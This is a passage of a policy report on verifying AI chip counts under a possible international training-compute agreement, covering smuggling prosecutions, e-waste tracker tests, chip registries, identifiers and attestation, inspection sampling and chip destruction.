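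Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. The accusations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents for illegal server exports (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

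### Why cases do not give a leakage rate

A proven case shows that a route exists, but not how common it is, because prosecutors and journalists find cases by following suspicions, and nobody knows how many chips moved without raising any. Measuring the leakage rate would require searching for every chip in a random sample of retired chips, and no investigation of the chip trade has done anything like this. If inspectors searched for 3,000 randomly chosen chips and found them all, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.1%.

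The smuggling cases are a weak guide to what a state would do under a treaty. The smugglers wanted profit and had to find customers, which is how reporters found them. According to Epoch AI, selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there could advertise fairly openly. A government running a covert program could order its own companies to hand over old chips, with no broker, listing or border crossing for anyone to notice. A government that intended to comply might shut down the resale market the smugglers depended on.

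## Tracker tests and prosecutions in electronics recycling

The Basel Action Network (BAN), a Seattle nonprofit that campaigns against dumping electronic waste in poorer countries, has tracked printers, monitors and desktop computers through the scrap trade. No published test appears to have done the same with retired accelerators. Lawsuits, prosecutions and government audits have also revealed several cases in which goods meant for destruction went back into use.

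### What the trackers found

The Basel Action Network (BAN) ran its first large test in the United States from July 2014 to December 2015, and MIT Senseable City Lab's *Tracking E-Waste Across the World* maps the results. According to The Intercept's *GPS Tracking Devices Catch Major U.S. Recyclers in Improper E-Waste Exports* (2016), BAN hid GPS trackers in 200 pieces of broken computer equipment and left 149 with recyclers, 49 with thrift stores and two with retailers. Sixty-five of the 200 went abroad, mostly to Asia. BAN's final report covered 205 trackers, and Recycling Today reports that 40% of the equipment delivered for recycling was exported.

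The businesses that took the equipment had advertised themselves as "green" or "environmentally responsible", according to OPB's *The Circuit*. In a follow-up, BAN traced 16 more exports to seven companies. YubaNet (2017) reported that most of these companies had publicly promised never to let the electronics they processed go abroad.

The Basel Action Network's European tracker test used 314 devices in ten countries, from 17 in Hungary to 54 in Germany, according to European Recycling Platform's *Illegale e-waste exports, the map from Basel Action Network* (2019). Resource Recycling reports that 11 of the devices (3.5%) went to developing countries.

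| Test | Devices | Exported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2014–2015 | 200 | 65 | 32.5% | 26% to 39% |
| Ten European countries, 2017 | 314 | 19 | 6% | 4% to 9% |

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. The law may explain part of it, since the European Union bans exports of hazardous waste to developing countries, while US federal law restricts only a few kinds of electronic waste. The choice of recyclers may also have contributed to the gap. The intervals assume random samples, and BAN's critics say the American sample was not random.

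Neither figure measures the share of chips a registry would lose track of, because a registry could lose a chip that never leaves the country and still track one that does.

### BAN's work in 2025 and 2026

Newer investigations by the Basel Action Network (BAN) rely more on trade records. Its report *Following the Smoke* (2025) names ten US brokers that appear to have exported more than 10,000 containers of possible electronic waste, worth over $1 billion, between January 2023 and February 2025. Malaysia was the main destination. BAN combined shipping data with field visits and some trackers, including ones in equipment it had dropped off at the retailer Best Buy.

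This evidence is weaker than a tracker test because BAN inferred the contents of most of the containers. Snowden (2025), in *BAN report links brokers to surge in US e-scrap exports*, writes that exporters often declared loads as scrap metal or new electronics. Snowden adds that BAN does not accuse the ten companies of specific crimes but wants regulators and auditors to review their shipments.

In September 2026 the Basel Action Network (BAN) turned to AI hardware, using a projection instead of trackers. *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026) predicts that the AI boom will retire 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes of equipment a year by 2030, including cooling and power systems as well as phones and computers outside data centers. For AI servers alone, VU Amsterdam reports an estimate of 131,000 to 225,000 tonnes. BAN estimates that servers, accelerators and racks make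 up only 13% of a data center's equipment by mass, so recycling statistics in tonnes are almost useless for counting chips. A later part of BAN's series will cover reuse.

The Basel Action Network (BAN) also continues to follow containers. Its list of 2026 activities includes a request that Indonesia send back 914 seized containers of suspected electronic waste and publish the container numbers. Outsiders could then check whether each container had left.

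### How the recyclers answer

Six of the ten brokers did not reply to questions for *The U.S is drowning Southeast Asia in a 'hidden tsunami'* (Ghosal, 2025). Semsotai said it exports only working components for reuse and accused BAN of bias. PPM Recycling said it follows all regulations and uses certified partners, and Greenland Resource said it was reviewing the matter. Corporate eWaste Solutions said it follows strict environmental standards but treats some details of where and how it handles materials as industrial secrets, which a chip registry could not accept.

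The industry had raised broader objections to the earlier tests. The recycler Advanced Technology Recycling called them a "witch hunt" against companies that refused to adopt e-Stewards, BAN's own certification. BAN replied in Resource Recycling (2018) that it routinely sends trackers to e-Stewards members too. A critic in Resource Recycling (2016) complained that BAN had targeted recyclers it already suspected and not released its full data, and warned that a tracker inside a shredder could endanger workers. Lingelbach (2017), who then headed the organization behind the competing R2 certification, wanted investigators to look into each destination before BAN damaged a company's reputation.

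If BAN did target recyclers it suspected, its 32.5% export rate is too high for the industry as a whole. But 65 devices still went abroad, and a criminal case later confirmed one of BAN's discoveries. Its trackers had exposed Total Reclaim, a large Seattle recycler that held e-Stewards certification. The two owners pleaded guilty to fraud, and in 2019 a federal court sentenced each of them to 28 months in prison. They had promised customers responsible recycling but, despite certification audits, sent more than 8 million pounds of flat-screen monitors to Hong Kong over about seven years.

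An earlier prosecution also began with an investigation by outsiders. In 2008 the CBS program *60 Minutes*, working with BAN, followed a container from Executive Recycling's yard in Colorado to Hong Kong. In December 2012 a jury convicted the company and two executives of fraud and illegal exports.

### Apple's missing phones

Apple's dispute with the recycler GEEP Canada is closer to the problem of chip destruction, because the goods were valuable and the contract required GEEP to shred them. *The details on Apple's lawsuit against GEEP Canada* (Paben, 2020) describes the court records. An agreement from November 2014 gave GEEP 45 days to destroy each device and required it to send Apple certificates of destruction. Apple recorded the serial numbers of all the devices it shipped to GEEP from January 2015 to December 2017, about 576,000 iPhones, iPads and watches.

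Apple then found that some of the phones on its list were active on cellular networks in China. Its auditors made a surprise visit in August 2017 and discovered irregular paperwork, along with two bins of intact watches in an area without cameras. *Apple iPhone Recycling Program Has Secrets* (Carr, 2024) gives Apple's count of missing devices as at least 99,975, or about 17% of the shipments, while ITPro's *Apple recycling partner accused of reselling over 100,000 devices* gives 103,845, or 18%. The true number may be higher, because Apple could not detect devices without a cellular connection.

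GEEP did not dispute that someone had resold the devices. It blamed three "rogue employees", whereas Apple said managers had taken part. Apple sued in January 2020, but the case never went to trial and no judge decided who was responsible. MacTech's *Lawsuit battle between Apple and GEEP Canada mysteriously disappears* (2025) reports that the court dismissed the suit "without costs" in January 2025.

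The audit took place 31 months after the first shipments on Apple's list. A similar delay would be serious under a compute threshold, because in that time a thousand H100s running at 50% of their FP8 speed could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the estimated training compute for GPT-5.

Weight records did not reliably show how much was lost. Apple concluded that at least 11,766 pounds of hardware had vanished, which is only 53 grams for each missing device, less than half the weight of the lightest iPhone. Workers may have stripped some devices first, but Apple also alleged that GEEP employees had altered the records to account for the missing weight. Carr describes redacted legal filings about another alleged theft, at Tes-Amm in Singapore in 2015, in which the plant's incoming and outgoing weights still matched because workers had mixed in other scrap. Tes-Amm would not confirm or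 discuss any client relationship. Inspectors would need to match individual serial numbers to catch such a substitution.

In a similar dispute, Microsoft sued a Phoenix recycler in 2015 over more than 70,000 Office key cards. The recycler should have destroyed the cards, but they reached the black market. The recycler said it had suspected an employee and alerted the police. The companies settled in 2017.

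### Tests of military surplus

Owners can also lose control of goods by releasing them to the wrong person. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested this by sending undercover buyers to obtain surplus military equipment.

GAO (2006) found that the military had sold the public thousands of items that it should have destroyed. At liquidation sales, its investigators bought body armor inserts of a type troops still used, two test sets for guided missile radar, and parts for F-14 fighters. In June 2006, investigators posing as contractor employees obtained about $1.1 million worth of sensitive equipment from two warehouses, including launcher mounts for shoulder-fired missiles.

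Another GAO test succeeded 11 years later. Officials had discovered that a program giving surplus equipment to police had approved an illegitimate agency, according to The Marshall Project's *How Fake Cops Got $1.2 Million in Real Weapons* (2017). GAO then invented a law enforcement agency, which obtained more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles (GAO, 2017). Fox News quotes GAO's finding that the requests were approved in less than a week. Staff at two of the three pickup sites did not check the investigator's identification. The Defense Department agreed with GAO's four recommendations.

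GAO's tests revealed weaknesses within weeks that routine paperwork had not, though they do not give a failure rate. Inspectors under an AI agreement could use the same method, for example by trying to buy registered chips in the name of an invented company. But they would need the host government's permission, and a state running a covert program could warn its dealers.

### What a certificate of destruction proves

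A commercial certificate of destruction is a statement from a recycler to its customer. It usually gives the customer's name, the date, place and method of destruction, and either serial numbers or a total weight. An employee of the recycler signs it. Normally no government office receives a copy, and the customer may be the only outsider who reads it.

The customer can check the certificate by auditing the plant, as Apple did. But a company that has paid someone to take away worthless equipment has little reason to spend more proving it is gone. According to Apple, GEEP issued certificates for devices that were later working in China.

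Many certificates cite the data-erasure standard NIST 800-88. Its three levels (clear, purge and destroy) all concern whether anyone could recover the data. A recycler can meet the strictest level by shredding a server's drives while all eight of its accelerators still work. The recycler's certificate would be truthful, but an inspector could not use it as evidence that any processor had been disabled.

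### What R2 and e-Stewards auditors check

The two main certifications for electronics recyclers are R2, administered by Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI), and e-Stewards, run by the Basel Action Network (BAN). Auditors look at a company's environmental management, worker safety, data security, and how it chooses and checks the firms that receive its material. BAN says it created e-Stewards because R2 does not always prohibit exports of hazardous waste to developing countries.

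Eight of the ten brokers in BAN's 2025 investigation held certificates under R2v3, the current version of R2. Mike Easterbrook of SERI told Snowden that R2v3 makes the last certified facility responsible for verifying where controlled material ends up. In practice, the seller has to check its own buyers. SERI said it would treat BAN's findings as a tip and follow up where appropriate.

Best Buy requires its recyclers to hold either R2 or e-Stewards certification and to undergo recurring audits, yet BAN says that some of the trackers it left with the retailer later appeared in overseas shipments. Best Buy has since begun testing additional audits. BAN also wants certification bodies to make unannounced visits. These would help with goods still in the building, but an auditor cannot see a container that left the week before. The trackers that BAN sends to e-Stewards members come closer to what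 a chip registry needs, because they show what happened to a particular item.

### What the Basel Convention adds

The Basel Convention is a treaty on moving hazardous and other waste across borders. Under its 2025 amendments, almost all electronic scrap requires prior informed consent, meaning the importing country must agree before a shipment leaves. Members may not trade this waste with nonmembers unless they have a separate agreement. The United States has never ratified the convention, so an American exporter may break no US law by sending a shipment that the receiving country must refuse.

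Importing countries can still enforce the rules at their ports. Malaysia began seizing shipments in May 2024 after the Basel Action Network (BAN) sent it alerts, and Thailand seized 238 tons of American electronic waste at Bangkok's port in May 2025.

The consent papers would give a chip registry a second record of who sent scrap to whom, but they describe types and quantities of waste, not individual chips. They also generally do not apply to working equipment bought for reuse. Semsotai's defense relies on that distinction, and a used H100 that has passed a test is a product, not waste. The rules would therefore cover dead chips better than working ones, although inspectors have more need to track the working ones. Governments discussed electronic waste again in Geneva in June 2026, ahead of a full conference in Panama in 2027, according to BRS Conventions' *UN Basel Convention Working Group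 Advances Global Action on Hazardous Waste* (2026).

### How far this applies to accelerators

The export rates for monitors and printers should not be used to estimate how many chips are missing. An old monitor can cost more to recycle properly than its materials are worth, so a recycler may save money by exporting it, whereas an accelerator is worth selling. By BAN's figures, an average container of suspected waste was worth about $100,000, roughly the price of four used H100s on Stoa's marketplace. Linda Li of Li-Tong told Resource Recycling that retired AI hardware will be "more valuable per rack than anything the industry has dealt with before".

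The high value of AI chips gives thieves a stronger motive and makes a small theft matter more. Apple claimed about $22.6 million in damages for lost profits and harm to its brand from roughly 100,000 devices. The same sum would buy about 870 used H100s, enough for about 110 servers, which together could perform 10^24 FLOP in just under two weeks.

A company that can sell a chip for $26,000 also has a reason to keep count, and will probably notice if a pallet of them disappears. It has much less reason to do so if an agreement orders it to destroy the chips, because it no longer expects any income from them. The recycler would then hold goods that it could sell for far more than its fee for shredding them, much as GEEP did.

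Apple also had advantages that inspectors might lack. It wanted the devices destroyed, and it could detect the stolen phones when they connected to cellular networks. In a covert program, the owner, the recycler and the government could all be working together, so no cheated customer would complain. The chips could also run on a private network hidden from outsiders. Inspectors would have to catch a false certificate at the recycling plant, since they could not count on finding the chips later.

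Governments could afford a tracker test on accelerators. Two hundred used A100s would cost $560,000 to $900,000 at the dealer's prices from April 2026. If testers sent them to randomly chosen recyclers and accounted for every one, they could say with 95% confidence that recyclers lose fewer than about 1.5% of the chips they receive. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 chips, which would cost $8 million to $14 million. Testers could avoid most of that cost by putting trackers on chips that owners were already retiring.

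## How proposed registries would follow a chip through resale and repair

Some researchers want inspectors to track chips instead of data centers, partly because few companies make the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that secret data centers may be hard to detect and that several smaller sites may soon be able to train one model together. Resale weakens the argument based on the small number of chipmakers, because a registry also needs reports from resellers. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors of AI chips (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), but the resellers that buy from them are mostly small firms scattered around the world.

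Suppose a cloud company sells eight servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte A100s, to a broker, who resells them to eight different buyers. Together the 64 chips are about as fast as 20 H100s, which exceeds the limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A single server is as fast as 2.5 H100s and has half the permitted memory, so it falls well below the limit.

### Who would report the sale

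*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory that links every AI chip's unique ID to its owner. The entry begins when the chip reaches its first owner and must be updated whenever an owner resells or damages the chip. If a cloud company sold 64 chips to a broker, who resold them to eight buyers, the company would report the sale to the broker, and the broker would report the eight new owners. Inspectors would test the directory by asking owners to show them randomly chosen chips. If the broker failed to report a sale, the directory would still list the broker as the owner, and inspectors would know whom to ask. Shavit would exempt chips bought by individuals as long as those chips remain a small fraction of the total.

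An international registry could also be a ledger to which chip producers, sellers and resellers all report their transfers. If both sides of each sale had to report it, comparing their lists of serial numbers could reveal a discrepancy within days. Under random inspections alone, inspectors would find the discrepancy only if they happened to pick one of the chips involved.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, outlines a stricter system as an illustration, not a recommendation. States would report the identifier and location of every advanced AI chip. Data-center chips would be allowed only in production plants, data centers, storage sites, and destruction plants, or in time-limited transit between them. The broker could keep the servers in a declared warehouse but could not sell one to a buyer who planned to run it in an office. Baker also suggests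 requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Otherwise, a warehouse manager could always tell inspectors that the chip they wanted had just left.

The draft by Scher and colleagues covers the cloud company's sale to the broker well. The 14 days' notice gives the agreement's technical body time to compare serial numbers, and the body can also demand chain-of-custody records and send inspectors to watch the transfer. The notice is important because the register alone could be 90 days out of date, and a thousand H100s could reach the draft's training limit in only 12 days. Sales within and between member states are approved by default. The broker's warehouse would be a monitored site, because the limit applies to chips stored in one place even if they are not connected.

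The broker's own sales are a bigger problem. States have to list only the chips in clusters above the limit, so once the broker sells the servers separately, the next register can legally omit all 64 chips. The draft still requires notice of any later transfer, but without a list of the chips, inspectors couldn't tell if a notice was missing.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes a US registry of exported chips. Owners would have to report reselling, destroying or losing a chip. The paper suggests that the government could exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips while that part of the market stays small. This exemption would cover every sale by a broker whose customers each buy eight chips.

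| Design | Who reports a resale | What the registry knows after the broker's eight sales |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Owners | The new owner of each chip, if the broker reports honestly |
| Ledger of transfers | Producers, sellers and resellers | The new owner of each chip, with a second report to check if buyers must file one |
| Baker | States | The declared site of each chip |
| Scher and colleagues | States, 14 days in advance | A notice of each sale, but no continuing entry in the register |
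| CNAS (2023) | Owners of exported chips | Possibly nothing, because of the exemption |

### What US law covers after a resale

No government runs a registry like these, but US export law already applies to some resales. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, the restrictions still apply after a chip is sold, so a foreign company that resells it to a prohibited buyer breaks US law. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what later owners do unless the companies know that a reseller plans to divert the chips. They must ask questions when there are warning signs, and choosing not to look does not remove that duty.

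The United States can fine a foreign reseller that breaks the law or seek its managers' extradition, but it usually needs another government's help to see the company's records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document checks are most useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers, though checks limited to those sales would miss most of the secondary market.

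An agreement could assign responsibility more clearly. Shavit suggests that if unfinished chips go missing during manufacturing, the most recent holder should be responsible. If the same rule applied to used chips, the cloud company would remain responsible for all 64 until the broker had confirmed each serial number, so it would have a reason to avoid brokers who kept poor records.

US export filings would not be enough to run such a system, because they show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has. The nearest thing to a continuing register covers foreign data centers that the US government has approved in advance as "validated end users". These data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

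CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces US export controls, use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, is re-exported or changes owner. Such a rule would cover used chips directly, at least outside the United States.

Congress has considered tracking a chip's location instead of its owner. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced AI chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as preventing illegal shipments to foreign adversaries, especially China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. In September, Avellar and Grunewald still described the technology as under consideration in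 legislation. A location check could keep working after a foreign owner resold the chip. But the bill concerns exports, so it would not create a record of sales between American companies.

### How inspectors can tell one chip from another

All these systems need an identifier that stays with the chip. The replicas in the Super Micro case showed that a label is the weakest kind, because someone can move it to another machine. Nvidia's management software can read two more identifiers from a working A100 or H100. One is a serial number that matches the one printed on the circuit board. The other belongs to the processor itself and does not appear on any label.

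The H100 can also prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A chip with a copied serial number would fail this process, called attestation. Nvidia introduced this form of attestation with the H100, so inspectors could not use it on A100s.

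| Identifier | A100 | H100 | If a repairer moves the processor to another board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Yes | Yes | Stays on the old board or server |
| Board serial number | Yes | Yes | Normally changes |
| Processor's own identifier | Yes | Yes | Should stay the same |
| Key for attestation | No | Yes | Should stay the same |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with attestation on a powered-on chip, since attestation takes more time. For A100s, inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers and close physical examination. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's system needs, and that upgrading them might be impossible.

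Keys are not completely secure either. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's location. Shavit thinks that a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, but that most such attacks would leave damage an inspector could see. Visible damage is less helpful as a sign of tampering on used chips, because a legitimate repair can leave marks too. Inspectors would need the repair workshop's records to tell the two apart.

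Location checks measure how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server nearby. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick response shows that the chip cannot be far away. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia's system will reportedly start with its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

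The method works only when a chip is installed and connected to a network. A used chip may spend months in a warehouse or workshop, and the lack of a response would not show whether it was in storage, broken or gone. The registry would need a declared storage address for each disconnected chip and a date after which inspectors would visit.

### What a repair does to the record

Suppose a technician replaces a faulty module in one of the broker's servers. The server keeps its serial number but now contains seven of its original chips and one replacement. If the workshop then moves the faulty module's processor to a new board, the board serial number changes. A registry based on board numbers would show one missing chip and one unknown chip, although both would be the same processor.

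A registry should base each entry on the processor's own identifier and treat the board and server numbers as details that can change. The repair workshop would report which processor arrived, which board it left on, and what happened to the old board. The registry would also need a record, made while the chip still worked, that matched the electronic identifier to the markings on the processor package, because software cannot read a dead chip's identifier and the draft treaty would still count that chip as working.

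If chip replacements went unreported, errors would build up in the registry. At the Delta system's replacement rate, which Avellar and Grunewald put at about 0.45% a year, about 1.8% of entries would be wrong after four years, or 18,000 in a registry of a million chips. Most of those errors would be harmless, but inspectors could not tell which ones.

Repair workshops also receive chips that their owners never registered. Scher and colleagues would include repairers in black-market monitoring. If every workshop had to look up a chip in the registry before repairing it, inspectors would learn about unregistered chips from honest repairers. The rule would have little effect on a workshop run by a covert program, but it would cut that program off from the rest of the repair trade.

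### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors do not have to see every chip to notice that many are missing. Suppose the registry lists N chips, m of them are missing, and inspectors ask to see n chips chosen at random. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is about

(1 − n/N)^m.

To find at least one missing chip with probability p, inspectors therefore need to check about

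n = N × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/m)).

If 1,000 chips (m) are missing from a million (N), inspectors would need to check 2,991, or about 3,000, to have a 95% chance (p) of picking at least one missing chip. CNAS uses a slightly different formula, ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − m/N), which gives 2,994. Baker uses the same formula as CNAS and notes that it slightly overstates the number needed because it assumes inspectors could pick the same chip twice.

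CNAS estimated in 2023 that each inspection would cost about $200, on top of fixed costs of nearly $11 million a year for a program that could handle 30,000 inspections. Checking 3,000 chips would add about $600,000. Inspectors would have to check many more chips if a smaller number of missing chips were dangerous. For each training limit, the table shows how many chips they would have to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, if just enough H100s to reach that limit in 740 days were missing.

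| Limit on training | H100s needed | Checks in a registry of 1 million | Checks in a registry of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 72,000 | 3.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 400 | 7,500 | 373,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 | 750 | 37,400 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 40,000 | 75 | 3,740 |

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, a registry of 50 million chips would need about 37 inspectors for a limit of 10^26 FLOP and 373 for 10^25. Both numbers are realistic, since the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 active inspectors in 2021. A limit of 10^24 would require 3,600 inspectors for just one round of checks a year.

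These calculations assume that inspectors choose chips at random, that owners cannot learn the choice in advance, that nobody can pass off a substitute as the requested chip, and that all the chips are equally likely to be missing. CNAS proposes inspecting trusted cloud companies less often and riskier buyers more often. That saves work if inspectors judge the risk correctly, but a program that obtained its chips from a trusted company would be harder to catch.

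Unreported repairs would make missing chips harder to identify. A sample of 3,000 entries from the registry of a million would include about three of the 1,000 missing chips, along with roughly 54 entries that were wrong because of the replacements described above. Inspectors would have to investigate all 57 to find the three missing chips. Better repair records would save them more time than a slightly smaller sample would.

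Shavit would use sampling to find chips that took part in a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and inspectors would look for a fingerprint that the owner could not explain. To catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days with 90% probability, they would need to check about 77,000 chips a year out of 10 million. This method would reveal misuse even when no chip was missing, but it would not work on old chips that cannot run the recording software.

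### Asking owners to send a chip

Avellar and Grunewald describe a cheaper way to check chips at random. The inspecting agency would choose serial numbers from a registry and tell the owners to send those chips by established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would look for swapped serial numbers and replicas before returning the chips. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it for export controls.

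The burden on owners would be small, because data centers already have procedures for removing broken chips, and the agency could lend replacements. A broker holding uninstalled chips would have even less trouble. Receiving offices would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

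A successful return shows that the owner could get hold of the chip quickly, but not that it came from its declared building. That may be enough for export controls, which mainly aim to keep chips out of certain countries. But a covert program could be in the owner's own country, so inspectors under an international agreement would sometimes have to go to the racks and choose the chips on arrival. For other inspections, states would probably prefer the neutral site that Shavit suggests to a foreign embassy.

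### Chips that owners no longer claim to have

Random checks of an owner's inventory work only for chips the owner claims to still have. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips reports retiring 20,000, and 1,000 of those go to a covert program. Inspectors could check all 80,000 remaining chips and find nothing wrong.

Inspectors would also have to sample the reported departures. Since 1,000 of the 20,000 reports (5%) are false, a random sample of about 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false report. Each check would take longer, though, because inspectors would have to find the chip at the buyer's site or obtain reliable evidence that it was destroyed. A chip that had passed through several brokers could take weeks to trace.

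Inspectors would do better to start from the manufacturer's list of chips it has made, because an owner could not remove a chip from that list by reporting it sold, scrapped or lost. They would pick serial numbers from the list and ask the last known holder of each chip to show it or prove where it went. Shavit's directory would supply such a list for new chips because it starts from the production line. Shavit also proposes investigating any owner who reports losing a large number of chips or destroying them beyond recognition.

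### Rebuilding the records of old chips

The manufacturer's list matters even more for chips sold before a registry exists. Scher and colleagues would use past sales records from chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. National authorities would compare these records with the clusters that owners declared, and international inspectors could check samples. Scher and colleagues think even classified government programs probably bought their chips through channels that left some trace.

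A seller's records will usually lead to a chip's first buyer. But US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, so a seller may already have deleted the paperwork for an A100 it exported in 2020. If the first buyer has since sold the chip through a broker, inspectors need records from both the buyer and the broker to trace it. If they find a server's serial number but no list of its processors, the server maker's assembly records could show which ones were installed.

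Inspectors could estimate how many chips are untraceable before trying to fix the problem. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia has sold roughly a million A100s and A800s since 2022. If inspectors picked 3,000 of them at random from Nvidia's shipment records and could not find 300, they could estimate with 95% confidence that between 9% and 11% of the total were untraceable, or about 90,000 to 110,000 chips. Some of those would be broken or in storage, but the agreement's members would at least know roughly how many chips were missing before choosing a training limit.

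Scher and colleagues suggest finding the chips by paying their owners. Governments could buy old chips outright, or owners could keep ownership but move the chips into monitored buildings, perhaps in return for subsidized electricity. These offers would appeal most to owners whose chips had little resale value. When chip prices are high, as in mid-2026, governments would have to pay much more to compete with brokers.

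Shavit accepts that authorities may never locate some older chips. The stock of unmonitored chips then sets a lower bound on the size of training run that the system can reliably detect. Shavit expects these chips to matter less as newer ones improve. That is true for building the most advanced models, but an A100 will take just as long to reach a fixed FLOP limit in 2030 as it does today.

### Small lots, bankrupt owners and nonmembers

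Exempting small lots protects hobbyists and researchers and saves inspectors from visiting thousands of offices. But three lots of 16 H100s would contain 48 chips, and 40 are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 740 days. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids anyone to combine small lots into an unmonitored cluster. To enforce this, they suggest sting operations in which police pose as buyers or sellers, though they do not think these would work against a government.

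An agreement could exempt small owners from inspections but still track their purchases in the registry. The seller of an eight-chip server would record the chips' serial numbers and the buyer's name, and the registry would total each buyer's purchases. Inspectors would then notice if one company bought a server from each of 20 brokers. They would find it harder to detect 20 companies secretly working together, although shared addresses, directors or payments might reveal the connection.

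When a company goes bankrupt, the people who know where its chips are may lose their jobs before anyone sells the hardware. The draft's articles on chips have no special rule for bankruptcy. The draft's duties fall on states, so they would continue after the company failed, but the state would need someone to count the chips and give notice of each sale. The simplest answer is to make the court-appointed administrator the registered holder from the first day and forbid any auction until inspectors have compared the chips with the last register. Lenders who accepted chips as security may have their own lists of serial numbers, which would be a useful check.

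Sales to countries outside the agreement are the hardest to track because inspectors normally have no right to follow the chips there. Scher and colleagues would refuse such sales by default. Nonmembers could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors could monitor their use. If the agreement allowed a sale, the registry should treat the chips as outside its control unless the buyer accepted regular inspections. Chips that nonmembers already owned would remain untracked, so the registry's accuracy would depend as much on how many major chip owners join as on its resale rules.

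### Whether few loose chips would remain

Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once states have cataloged the clusters, but the ownership data give some reason to doubt this. Koopmanschap and Barten's count leaves about a million H100-equivalents unexplained, and Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

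Many of the million unexplained chips are probably in ordinary data centers whose owners have never published their purchases, and mandatory reporting would reveal them. But even if inspectors found 99% of the million, the remaining 10,000 would be 250 times as many as a program would need to reach 10^24 FLOP in 740 days.

Later retirements would add to that number, and the draft's timetable for registering clusters never extends to individual chips. Recording small sales as they happen would take much less work than searching for the chips later, since the seller has the serial numbers when the servers ship.

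## How destruction could be verified

Inspectors can check a reported sale by asking the buyer to show them the chip. If an owner falsely reports shredding a chip, there is no buyer to ask, and inspectors will probably never discover the lie unless the chip turns up somewhere, as Apple's phones did. Suppose an owner retires 10,000 H100s, shreds 9,900 and reports all of them destroyed. The registry would have 10,000 closed entries, but the owner would still have 100 chips, more than twice as many as a program needs to reach 10^24 FLOP in 740 days. To catch this, inspectors would have to check the chips at the shredder.

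### The rule in the draft treaty

Under Article V, paragraph 7 of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, broken, defective, surplus and otherwise decommissioned chips count as working until the agreement's technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. States may destroy chips only under oversight and by methods the technical body has approved, and they must send it a destruction certificate for its records. Nobody may salvage or resell components unless the body expressly allows it.

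Under this rule, an owner cannot remove a chip from the register just by reporting it dead. Seventeen dead H100s in a storeroom exceed the draft's limit for unmonitored chips, so they must be kept in a declared facility. The ban on unsupervised destruction matters because if an owner crushes 500 chips in private, inspectors have the same evidence as if the owner had hidden them.

The draft leaves the approved methods to an annex that nobody has written. It accepts "rendering permanently inoperable" as an alternative to destruction, without specifying how much damage is enough. The register also leaves out small owners, because it covers only clusters above the limit. Someone with eight broken H100s could throw them away or sell them to a repairer, and no list would show them missing.

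If governments bought broken chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest, they could reach some of these owners. The price would have to compete with what repairers can pay. A used H100 is worth about $26,000, and Chinese workshops charged up to $2,800 for a repair. If half of all repairs succeed (an assumption, because the workshops published no success rate), a repairer could pay up to

0.5 × $26,000 − $2,800 = $10,200

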